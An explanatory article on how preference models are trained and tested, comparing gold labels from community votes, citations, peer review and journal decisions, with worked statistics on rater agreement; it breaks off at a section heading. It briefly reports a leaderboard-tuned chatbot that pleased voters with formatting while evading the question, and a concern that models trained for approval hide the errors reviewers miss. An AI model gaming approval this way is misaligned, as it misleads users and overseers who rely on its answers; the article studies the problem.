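# Testing preference models on hard questions judged by experts instead of community votes

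## Preference models and the test sets that score them

A preference model, or reward model, is a machine-learning model that scores answers so that the answer people would judge better gets the higher score. AI developers use such models wherever they need to estimate human judgement and cannot ask a human each time.

Researchers check how far the model's scores can be trusted by running it on a test set of preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same question, or two texts of the same kind, with a gold label that marks which one is treated as better. Most gold labels have come from crowds, through upvotes on forums, votes between rival chatbots or citations of papers. These labels are less reliable when few of the voters can assess the question, so researchers have begun to build test sets from hard questions that experts write, check or rate.

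### From comparisons to a score

A preference model usually begins as a copy of a language model. Its developers replace the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Then they train the model on human choices. As Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues describe in *RewardBench* (2024), labellers see a prompt and, most often, two answers, and pick one. The data lists their pick as "chosen" and the other answer as "rejected".

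Training needs a rule that connects two scores with one choice. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or 0.73, so about 73 people in 100 would be expected to prefer A. Only the difference between the scores matters, so 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, and equal scores give 0.5. In training, each pair has a penalty of log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)). With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to lower the average penalty.

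The formula gives each answer a single score, but human preferences do not always fit such a ranking. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies a textbook on the subject, notes that preferences drift, depend on context and framing, have several dimensions, and can be circular on complex matters. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those choices. The problem is probably worst on difficult questions, where one answer may be more careful and the other more original.

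The best-known use of preference model scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A chatbot writes answers, the preference model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls preference models "proxy objectives" because the chatbot is trained to raise its score, which makes its answers better for people only to the extent that the model predicts their preferences correctly. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a second use, best-of-N sampling, in which a chatbot writes N answers, say sixteen, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This does not change the chatbot. The same selection can filter answers for later training, and preference models can also grade answers, for example when a laboratory compares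 two systems on thousands of prompts.

A model judge does the same job as a trained scorer without the special training. It is a general language model prompted to say which of two answers is better, or to rate each answer by itself. It can follow a written rubric and reason before it decides. A trained scorer reads one answer at a time, so order doesn't affect its scores, but a judge that reads two together can favour one because of its position. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, a benchmark of AI safety research proposals, found that swapping the order of a pair moved the judges' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so they averaged over both orders.

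### Three ways to score a judge

One of the prompts in *TASTE* comes from an imagined team that works on prompt injection, the trick of hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read. The team's benchmarks keep showing strong defences, yet in real use new attacks get through that look nothing like the test set. What research would help? Suppose that experts have read two proposals, A and B, and prefer A, and that a preference model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.7. (These numbers, and those that follow, are made up for the illustration.)

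Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model gives the higher score to the answer that the gold label prefers. The size of the gap does not matter, so a pair counts as correct even if the preferred answer scores 0.71 and the other scores 0.70. Random guessing would get 50%.

If two more proposals, C and D, are added, the model scores them at 1.5 and 0.1, and the experts still judge A the best, then the best-of-four rule requires the model to score A highest. It scores C highest, so it gets the item wrong, even though it correctly ranked A above B and D. Random guessing is right 25% of the time, and Malik and colleagues chose this format partly because the lower baseline leaves more room between guessing and a good model's score.

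Correlation with human ratings requires more from the experts, who have to rate each answer on a scale. If they rate the four proposals from 0 to 1 and give A 0.9, B 0.4, C 0.5 and D 0.1, the correlation with the model's scores is 0.75. The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely the two lists of numbers rise and fall together. For A and B alone it would be exactly 1, since any two points lie on a straight line, so the measure is informative only over many answers. It also depends on which answers are in the set. D, which the experts and the model both put last, accounts for nearly two thirds of the covariance behind the 0.75. A set with many very bad answers therefore makes a model that can only spot those answers look better than it is.

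So the same model with the same scores is right by the first measure, wrong by the second and fairly good by the third. Results from benchmarks with different formats are therefore not directly comparable. When a benchmark's labels contain errors, its noise ceiling, the best score a perfect judge could expect, is below 100%.

### RewardBench and the sets before it

Until 2024, people who trained a preference model mostly tested it on a held-back part of a training dataset, often Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection or OpenAI's Learning to Summarize. Lambert and colleagues describe three problems with this practice. The labellers had disagreed so often that accuracy on such sets topped out somewhere between 60 and 70%, so a model that scored 68% might be mediocre or might be about as good as the labels allow. Some of the models that did well had trained on other parts of the same collections.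 Newer collections such as UltraFeedback and Nectar had no test portion.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) opened a public leaderboard for preference models on 20 March 2024. Its announcement post, *RewardBench* (2024), covered over 30 models, and the paper soon covered more than 80. The benchmark held 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, in four sections: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Its designers wanted pairs in which the reason for preferring one answer was subtle but verifiable. In the coding pairs, the two programs often differed by a word or a symbol, and one had a bug. In much of the hard chat section, the rejected answer looked good but answered a slightly different question.

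The best open model, an 8-billion-parameter trained scorer called ArmoRM, scored 89.0 overall. It got 96.9% on ordinary chat and 97.3% on reasoning but only 76.8% on hard chat, where several well-known models scored below chance. The best open model judge, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, scored 75.4 overall. The designers also ran the older preference sets, which they gave half weight because of their noise. None of the top twenty models passed 75.3% on these sets, which is roughly what one would expect if the labels were limiting the scores.

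These results are now dated. The models are from early 2024, the best of them scored close to the maximum on two of the four sections, and the same institute released a harder successor, RewardBench 2, in June 2025. The format of fixed answers, verified labels and a percentage score has lasted. It works because a sceptic can check a label by finding the bug in the rejected program, but for much of what people now want AI to do, the worse answer contains no such error to point to.

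### Where gold labels come from

Two of the four sources of labels for test sets are community records and checkable answers. Community records, the cheapest source, are the votes, karma and citations that people leave for their own reasons. For checkable answers, the builder takes questions with a known solution and pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. Malik and colleagues explain that an earlier benchmark, PPE, contains both kinds. Half of it comes from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two chatbots, and half from examinations in mathematics, science and programming. Across 17 preference models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on the two halves correlated at 0.93. On everyday prompts, community votes and answer keys seem to produce similar rankings, at least when the models are closely related, so the source of the labels may not always matter. The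 case for using experts rests on questions that are too hard for community voters to judge well.

The other two sources are experts who rate and experts who compare. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings. It covers what they call conceptual questions, such as whether free will exists, for which nobody has the answer or an accepted method of finding it. They argue that people who cannot settle such a question can still tell whether a particular objection to a particular argument is good, so they rate objections on strength, correctness, clarity and several other scales. *TASTE* (Baig and colleagues) uses comparisons, asking which of two research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The difference between the two methods is small, because the preference pairs in *TASTE* are derived from overall scores of 1 to 5 that the researchers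 gave each proposal. Both groups tested general language models as judges, so this evidence applies directly to model judges and only by extension to trained scorers.

### Hard to answer and hard to judge

Some questions are hard to answer but easy to judge. The Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, held that a map made of polynomials must have a polynomial inverse if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. On 20 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it. Checking it takes minutes. The determinant of the new map is −2 everywhere, and the mathematician John Baez (2026) gave three different inputs, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), that all produce the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. For example, the third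 coordinate of the output is 2x − x³z − 3x²y, which at the second input is 2 − 13/2 + 9/2 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that computer-checked verifications appeared the day of the announcement, and they add one of their own.

The question about prompt injection is the opposite case, because answers are easy to produce but even competent people struggle to tell which is better. Claude Opus 4.6, a general language model, wrote the 135 proposals that Baig and colleagues gave their researchers, three for each of 45 such questions. The researchers do this kind of research for a living, but when they scored the proposals alone, before any discussion, their preferences agreed with one another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

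Vagueness alone does not make a task hard to judge. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that nobody can say exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet anyone can check whether one is there. They are concerned with tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically wrong. This is worse than disagreement, because experts can agree and all be mistaken. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. If physicists in 1880 had labelled arguments about it, they would probably have agreed closely and favoured the wrong side. An expert-labelled test set needs agreement between experts, but that agreement does not prove the labels true.

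The distinction has become pressing because AI systems now do a good deal of research, and much research is hard to judge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, coding agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 agent-workdays of work for every human workday. People there still decide which ideas and results to pursue. Handing that choice to AI systems would require a trustworthy judge, and the evidence so far that models can fill that role is modest. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six leading models propose small experiments based on recent papers and rank them before another system ran them all. The models' first choices matched the most valued experiment more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that they did better than taking the experiment each model had written down first. The most valued experiment was the one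 that three language models ranked highest on average. Two of those three were among the six being tested, so the test itself relies on judges whose judgement is in question.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, all of which a public benchmark or an automated audit could measure. The researchers caution that the result may not extend to open-ended work. Where no such measure exists, developers rely on human approval or on a model that predicts it. Bowkis and colleagues expect that training models to win approval will remove the errors reviewers catch and leave the ones that are hardest for them to detect.

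The UK AI Security Institute, where Bowkis and colleagues work, has called for test sets that would help. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of its research agenda, asks for benchmarks that include "tasks without uniquely verifiable solutions, like research advice", and lists a preference-model benchmark for research advice among the problems on which the institute knew of no earlier work. It also asks builders to show that scores do not simply rise with the general progress that comes from more computing power and from training on checkable tasks, so that the benchmark does not just measure general ability. However, a benchmark with random labels would also meet this condition, because its scores would correlate with nothing. Scores that stay flat on a test of research advice are therefore informative only if the labels are first shown to carry some signal.

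## What votes, citations and review scores record

Anyone who turns community records into preference pairs has to work out what besides quality shaped the votes, citations and review scores.

### Turning upvotes into pairs

Paid human comparisons are expensive, and a developer may have only a few thousand to train on. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tried to get more out of such small collections by first training their preference models on millions of pairs from public websites. Most of these came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where readers vote on answers and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. The researchers gave each answer a score:

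score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the questioner accepted the answer

Answers with a negative vote count got a score of −1. For each question, two answers with different scores were drawn, and the higher-scoring one was labelled as better.

The first few votes count most because the score uses a logarithm. An answer with no upvotes scores 0 and an answer with one upvote scores 1, so a single vote can decide a pair. Answers with 100 and 170 upvotes both score 7, so they can form a pair only if the questioner accepted one of them. Acceptance adds about as much to the score as doubling the votes. That gives a lot of weight to one person, who didn't know the answer when they asked. The questioner can test an answer about a bug in a program by running the suggested code, but accepting an answer about the causes of a war probably shows only that the questioner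 found it convincing.

Stack Exchange supplied 5.8 million training pairs. Reddit supplied another 1.1 million, in which the comment with more upvotes counted as better. Another 1.4 million came from Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism, in which the restored text counted as better.

Askell and colleagues tested whether the models had learned anything useful by training them further on small sets of other judgements, including summaries ranked by paid workers and questions about ethics. With 500 pairs from these sets, models above roughly a billion parameters did significantly better if they had been trained on the community data first. With 5,000 pairs, the gain was smaller. So the community data carries information that transfers to judgements made elsewhere for other purposes.

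However, the information seems to be coarse. The models transferred better when the researchers discarded the ranking and trained them only to classify the better text as good and the worse text as bad. On average, this added 5 percentage points of accuracy at 500 pairs and 2 points at 5,000. The researchers' explanation is that a model has to unlearn one community's fine-grained ranking when the next task uses a different one. An experiment with scrambled lists of symbols supported this explanation.

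Training on the pairs alone also transferred poorly, and usually gave worse results than skipping the extra stage. The benefit appeared only when the model also learned to predict the words of the better text. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained only to score picks up trivial features such as length. If popular answers tend to be long, a model that has learned to prefer long answers will do well on a test set labelled by votes, and readers won't be able to tell from its score that length is the reason.

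### Correcting for early exposure

Comments posted early collect more votes because more people see them. Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky designed Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, to avoid this bias. They kept a pair only if the comment with the higher score was posted later. That comment had less time to collect votes, so early exposure cannot explain its lead.

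One sample question comes from a cooking forum. Someone needs to separate ten pounds of raspberries into individual seeds and has been using tweezers. One commenter suggests Pectinex, an enzyme that cooks use to break down the connective tissue in citrus fruit. Another explains that raspberry juice leaves a bright stain that almost disappears within weeks.

As an invented example, suppose the enzyme comment is posted at 10:00 and ends with a score of 12, and the stain comment is posted at 14:00 and ends with 30. The stain comment scored higher despite having four fewer hours to collect votes, so the pair goes into the dataset with the stain comment labelled as better. If the scores were reversed, the enzyme comment's lead might be due to its four-hour head start, so the pair would be left out.

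The timing rule deals with exposure, but in the first case it produces a label that few cooks would agree with. The stain comment doesn't answer the question. It may simply be more fun to read, and the rule cannot correct for that.

Because the rule requires the preferred comment to be the later one, the first comment on a post can never be the preferred one unless another comment appeared in the same second. This holds even if the first comment is correct and no later comment outscores it. A model trained on the data might therefore learn to favour features typical of late comments, such as references to what others have already said.

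Many of the labels also depend on small differences in score. A comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes, and the dataset accepts any comment with a score of at least 2. A comment with a score of 3 can therefore be labeled better than a comment with a score of 2, a difference of one vote. The creators recommend reporting accuracy separately for narrow and wide margins. For the cooking forum, one model was trained only on pairs in which one comment had at least twice the other's score, with no more than five pairs from any post. It did better on most of the closer test pairs than a model trained on more data.

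Their own preference model, with 3 billion parameters, predicted 72.8% of the test labels, and a version about a quarter of the size predicted 72.0%. The small difference may mean that noise in the labels limited both models' accuracy, though two models are little evidence. A similar model's accuracy ranged from 65 to 80% across individual subreddits.

### The herding experiment

The timing rule assumes that voters judge each comment for themselves. On Reddit they can see its current score, and a high score might attract more votes. This effect is hard to detect in ordinary data, because good comments would collect votes anyway.

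Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor separated the two explanations with a randomised experiment on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit, published in *Science* in 2013. According to MIT News, the experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments. The researchers altered the ratings of randomly chosen comments and compared their later ratings with those of comments they had left alone. Because the choice was random, the comments whose ratings were raised were no better on average than the rest.

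When researchers boosted a comment's rating, the next person to see it was 32% more likely to rate it favourably. Boosted comments ended with average ratings 25% higher than untouched ones. Comments that the researchers had marked down also attracted more negative votes, but other readers more than offset these with positive votes. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that a comment's final rating depends partly on its initial one.

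In a preference pair, a 25% advantage would give a comment that should have scored 20 a score of 25, enough to beat a rival on 23. The timing rule doesn't prevent this, because the boosted comment may be the later one. A wide margin gives some protection, since the same boost would not change the label if the rival had 50.

The researchers found herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news. Labels from technical forums might therefore be less affected, but nobody knew what caused the difference. Matthew Jackson, a Stanford economist who was not involved in the study, asked whether it depended on how subjective or emotional a topic is. If subjectivity is the cause, votes on philosophy would be more prone to herding than votes on software. The creators of the Stanford dataset cite the experiment and acknowledge that their labels might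 have been different if people had voted without seeing the scores.

### Votes between chatbots

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, avoids both problems. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Neither answer has a head start, and the visitor sees no running score. The site then fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and ranks the chatbots by their estimated strength. The votes can also serve as gold labels for preference models, as they do in PPE.

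The votes still reflect the visitor's own taste. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site. The best-known case is a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, says Meta tuned it specifically for the leaderboard. When asked the time, it replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis but never gave a straight answer.

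Statisticians can correct for style by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + β(x_A − x_B))))

Here r_A and r_B are the strengths of the two chatbots, x_A and x_B measure some feature of their answers, such as length in hundreds of words, and β is how much voters reward that feature. If the two chatbots are equally strong, A's answer is 100 words longer than B's, and β is 0.4, the formula predicts that 60% of voters will choose A. The analyst estimates β and the strengths together from all the votes, then ranks the chatbots by strength alone, as if their answers had all been the same length. The arena's operators publish rankings with this kind of correction, which they call style control.

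The correction can only account for measured features. It overcorrects when a longer answer is better because of what it adds, such as a step the shorter answer skipped. It does not adjust for confident falsehoods, because the formula includes no measure of truth.

The most detailed criticism of the arena concerns how it is run. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers and found that the site let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before the release of Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been identical, the highest score would on average have been about two standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in a score) above their true strength.

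The critics also found that the site had retired 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired, and that it shared its data unevenly. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the votes and prompts, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. The critics disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

The operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says the site shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because this is better for users. The Decoder reported that the operators were considering some of the recommendations but saw factual errors in the paper, and that they denied that submitting several versions automatically gives a company an advantage. They also stressed that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. The software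 developer Simon Willison objected that this misses the main point, since a company can still try dozens of versions and release the winner. If voting continues after release, new votes will gradually correct for the winner's luck, which partly answers the statistical half of the complaint. But private testing also selects for models that really are better at pleasing arena voters, and new votes will not correct for that.

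The most relevant finding for preference models comes from Singh and colleagues, who trained a model on mixtures with different shares of arena data. As the share rose from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret this as overfitting to the arena, but it could also mean that arena votes are good training data, since either would raise the win rate on arena-style prompts. In both cases, arena voters have consistent preferences that a model can learn, and a high score on arena labels shows that it has learned them.

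### Citations as votes

Researchers also leave a public record, in the form of citations, and they may be better judges than visitors to a website. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use citations as labels in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They draw on the philosopher David Hume, who held that a standard of taste can come from the joint verdict of qualified judges. They argue that a paper's citations are such a verdict, since other researchers reach it over years by using the work.

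They define a paper's impact as the number of citations it can be expected to receive over its lifetime. Nobody can observe that number, so they label papers by the citations received so far. Older papers have had more time to be cited and some fields cite more than others, so each pair consists of two papers from the same field and period, one with significantly more citations than the other. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The judge sees both titles, abstracts and dates and has to say which paper has more citations.

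Tong and colleagues ran each of the 1,000 pairs in the main test set in both orders and required consistent answers, which is why some small models scored far below 50%. An open model with 30 billion parameters scored 69.7% before training on citation pairs and 82.7% afterwards. The trained model also scored 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, later than its training data, so it had not merely memorised the citation counts of older papers. GPT-5.4, a leading general model without this training, scored 81.6% on the main set, only slightly below the trained open model.

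The trained judge's correct choices may not all reflect scientific judgement. In one example from Tong and colleagues, it chooses between a new optimisation algorithm and a method for generating training data. It correctly picks the algorithm, on the grounds that algorithms stay useful for longer while data methods change quickly. This is a sensible way to predict popularity, but the same argument would apply if the algorithm paper were careless and the data paper excellent. General models may also recognise well-known papers from their titles.

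Citations also arrive slowly. Model builders can label newer papers by citation velocity, the rate of new citations, but this favours methods that others can reuse immediately over work that takes longer to absorb. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, add that citations depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks, and that editors can't see them when deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing. They prefer to use the editors' decisions as labels.

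### Review scores

Of these records, peer review scores are the closest to purpose-made expert labels, because reviewers are experts who have read the work and been asked about its quality. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws on reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes them. ICLR reviewers score a paper's soundness separately from its novelty and presentation.

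Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 submissions and kept those whose reviewers were confident and agreed closely. They labelled a paper sound if its average soundness score was 3 or more and unsound if it was 2 or less, and dropped the rest. They then used a language model to extract each remaining paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results, and discarded extractions that did not match the source. This left 1,099 proposals, about 3% of the submissions, so the benchmark consists of unusually clear cases.

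The labels have one obvious weakness. The reviewers had read the whole paper, including the results, and the models see only the plan. To find out how much this matters, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, one researcher to each proposal. The paper's results for the two sets of labels imply the following counts:

| | Experts: sound | Experts: unsound | Total |
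|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: sound | 69 | 50 | 119 |
| Reviewers: unsound | 17 | 191 | 208 |
| Total | 86 | 241 | 327 |

The two sources agreed on 260 proposals, or 80%, compared with about 56% expected if each had assigned the same numbers of labels at random. The reviewers' scores therefore carry some information about the plans, but when the two sources disagreed, the experts were usually stricter. They rejected 42% of the plans that reviewers had found sound and accepted only 8% of those that reviewers had found unsound. Good results may make a plan look sounder in hindsight, and the extracted plans may lack details that had reassured the reviewers. Some of the disagreement must also be individual error, because only one expert judged each proposal.

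Twelve general models judged the full set. With a standard prompt, they approved 92% of the sound proposals but 74% of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues call this an optimism bias, and tried to correct it with a prompt that told the models to reject anything not clearly rigorous. Approval of unsound proposals fell to 20%, and approval of sound ones fell to 36%. GPT-5.4, which had the best balance under the standard prompt, rejected every proposal under the stricter one.

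The models' average accuracy across sound and unsound proposals was 59% with the first prompt and 58% with the second. The strict prompt changed how readily the models judged proposals sound but barely changed their ability to tell sound proposals from unsound ones. Their accuracy rose slightly, from 59% to 63%, when expert labels replaced the reviewers' labels on the same 327 proposals. This would be expected if the reviewers' judgements rested partly on information the models did not have.

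Preference pairs would correct for a judge's optimism, because a judge that likes both proposals still has to pick one. They would not help it tell better proposals from worse ones.

### Journal decisions

Gong and colleagues tested judges against journals' decisions. Their main test set has 120 research pitches in management, each taken from an article published after June 2025. A pitch contains the research question and the theoretical framing but no methods, results or names. The gold label is the journal's standing, in one of four tiers from exceptional to limited, with 30 pitches in each tier. The management specialists among the authors assigned the 19 journals to tiers.

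The researchers trained models on 4,479 other pitches labelled in the same way and compared these models with general models and human experts. The experts were 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who each rated eight pitches. In a smaller experiment, the researchers showed some of the models two pitches at once and asked which was better.

| Judge | Four tiers (chance 25%) | Pairs (chance 50%) |
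|---|---|---|
| Eleven general models, average | 31.1% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, best of the eleven | 38.8% | 77.3% |
| Editors, individually | 36.2% | – |
| Editors, majority vote | 41.6% | – |
| GPT-4.1 after training | 55.0% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B after training, best single model | 59.2% | – |

The first column shows the main result. A small model with 4 billion parameters, trained on past decisions, matched the journals' tiers far more often than the editors' combined vote did, while the general models' accuracy was close to chance. The gap between the small model and the editors is large, although the comparison is not quite like for like because the editors' figure covers only the 89 pitches on which their vote was not tied.

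In the second column, the same general model that placed 39% of pitches in the right tier put 77% of pairs in the right order, and GPT-4.1 managed 76% before any special training. These scores are higher because a judge can get every tier wrong and still get the order right. If it calls an exceptional pitch strong and a limited pitch fair, both labels are wrong but the ranking is correct. Many of the general models made this kind of error. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches into a single tier, and six of the eleven models never used the lowest one. Half of the pairs were easier to order because they were more than one tier apart. Still, the 77% is more relevant than the 31% to whether general models can serve as preference models.

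Similarly, the editors hardly agreed on which tier a pitch belonged to, but they agreed moderately on which pitches were better than others. Nobody asked them to judge the pairs, so it is unclear whether the trained model would still outperform them in that format.

Gong and colleagues say the trained models learned the tacit standards of a field, which no single reviewer can put into words. The models might instead have learned something simpler. Journals have favourite topics and a recognisable way of framing them, and a model trained on thousands of labelled pitches can learn which topics go with which tier. The editors, who had no such training, were rating the pitches. Gong and colleagues reply that if surface cues revealed the tier, untrained models would have found them. But a model may need the labels to learn which cues matter.

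Shortening the pitches removed much of the framing. The trained GPT-4.1 then fell only from 55.0 to 49.2%, while its smallest version, GPT-4.1-nano, fell from 57.5 to 33.3%. The smaller model had evidently relied on the wording. The larger one had relied on it less or not at all, but a shortened pitch still reveals its topic.

Journal standards also change over time. A model trained on decisions from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% and rated too many pitches as exceptional, while the same model trained on recent decisions scored 58.3%. Gong and colleagues attribute this to rising competition for space in the top journals. They describe the tiers as a proxy for how a field evaluates work, and warn that models trained on them may also favor incremental research.

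The finding that general models are close to guessing may not hold for finished papers. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) had a general model score finance papers and then checked where they were published. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in one of the three leading finance journals within two years (about 9.4% rather than 6.5%), after allowing for the authors' reputation. The scores gave some information about the journals' decisions, but most of the papers with high scores did not appear in those journals.

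### The case for votes

There is still a good case for using community votes, starting with the amount of data they provide. Askell and colleagues got 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange alone, while the expert benchmark *TASTE* has 135 proposals. A large collection can reveal small differences between models and cover subjects for which no one would think to hire an expert.

Citations and forum votes also come from far more people than any panel could include, and errors that those people make independently tend to cancel out. A dozen specialists may have studied in the same departments and follow the same fashions, and a benchmark built on their opinions would reward a model for sharing them.

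The questions on community sites also come from people who wanted answers. Experts who write benchmark questions tend to choose what interests experts, so a preference model that does well on their questions may still be poor at predicting what ordinary users need.

Expertise may help less than expected. Besides the editors, Gong and colleagues recruited 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, whose majority vote matched the journal tier 40.8% of the time, nearly the same as the editors' 41.6%. The results stayed close when Gong and colleagues reduced the junior panel to the size of the senior one. Career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict who was accurate. If junior researchers do as well as editors, a builder has little reason to pay for editors, at least when the aim is to predict what journals publish.

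Aral, who co-authored the herding experiment, asked for systems that account for how crowds behave and did not want people to give up on crowds. Several remedies are simple, such as hiding the scores, showing both answers at once and dropping close pairs. The arena already does the first two. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the arena's votes and scores on examination questions rank related preference models in nearly the same order.

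### Questions that voters cannot check

The argument that many votes make a label reliable depends on voters making independent errors, and on hard questions they often don't. If a wrong answer is fluent and confidently worded, and most voters lack the knowledge to spot the mistake, they will tend to make the same error. More votes then make the wrong label look more certain. Hiding the scores from voters does not help, because they are all responding to the same persuasive text rather than copying one another.

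The Stanford dataset comes with a warning that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one. The warning makes an exception for the history forum askhistorians, where moderators expect answers to cite sources. People with some expertise therefore screen the answers there before votes determine which is preferred. Labels from that forum partly reflect expert judgment, so its success is little evidence of what votes would achieve without the moderators.

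The dataset also has fewer pairs from the fields where expertise matters most. It has 62,888 from the engineering forum and 50,367 from the main cooking forum, but only 3,541 from askhistorians and 3,041 from the social science forum. History, social science and philosophy together make up less than 6% of the test pairs, so a preference model could be useless on all three and lose only a few points overall. Fewer readers can also mean fewer votes per comment, so chance and herding have more influence on each label.

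The voters are also self-selected. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, and each forum attracts people who already like its subject. On a philosophy forum, an argument for a view that most regulars hold may get more votes than a better argument against it, and adding voters from the same forum would not correct this bias.

The most direct way to measure how much this matters is to have qualified people judge the same texts again. Surge AI did so with 500 votes from the arena and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, voters had preferred an answer containing a made-up quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. The 52% figure needs some caution because Surge AI sells human labelling and benefits if people distrust free votes. Arena visitors can also declare a tie, so the disagreements don't necessarily mean that voters picked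 the worse answer half the time.

The *Wizard of Oz* example is still useful because the question was easy. Anyone could have looked up the line, but the voters apparently didn't. Looking something up won't settle a question about prompt injection or free will, and a careful voter would need an hour and a good deal of background knowledge to judge the answers. Votes are easy to collect because people cast them quickly, which also makes them least reliable on questions that take time to judge.

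## The statistics of rater agreement and of small test sets

Experts still disagree after spending an hour on a question, so anyone who builds a test set from their judgements has to estimate how many of the labels are wrong. Hard questions have no answer key, so the main evidence is how often experts who worked separately reached the same judgement.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. As an invented example, two researchers sort 100 proposals into promising and unpromising:

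| | B: promising | B: unpromising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: promising | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A: unpromising | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 85 proposals. Much of this could be luck, because both of them call most proposals unpromising. If they had handed out the same numbers of labels without reading anything, they would both have said "unpromising" 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of the time and "promising" 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of the time, which makes 71%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most that was possible:

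kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If both researchers had split the proposals evenly, chance agreement would have been 50% and the same 85% would have given a kappa of 0.70. For the 327 research plans that conference reviewers and a second set of experts both labelled, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.53. In preference pairs the order of the two answers is arbitrary, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 2a − 1, where a is raw agreement.

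Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the example, the researchers disagree on 15% of proposals. Of their 200 labels, 35 are "promising", and two labels drawn at random from that pool would differ 29% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.29, or 0.48 again. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it works with any number of raters, with missing data, and with rating scales. A common version for scales squares the differences, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5. Alpha can be very low for subjective judgments. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), listeners in three countries rated how salty, sweet, bitter or sour pieces of music sounded, and alpha ranged from 0.10 to 0.19.

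### Testing for any signal at all

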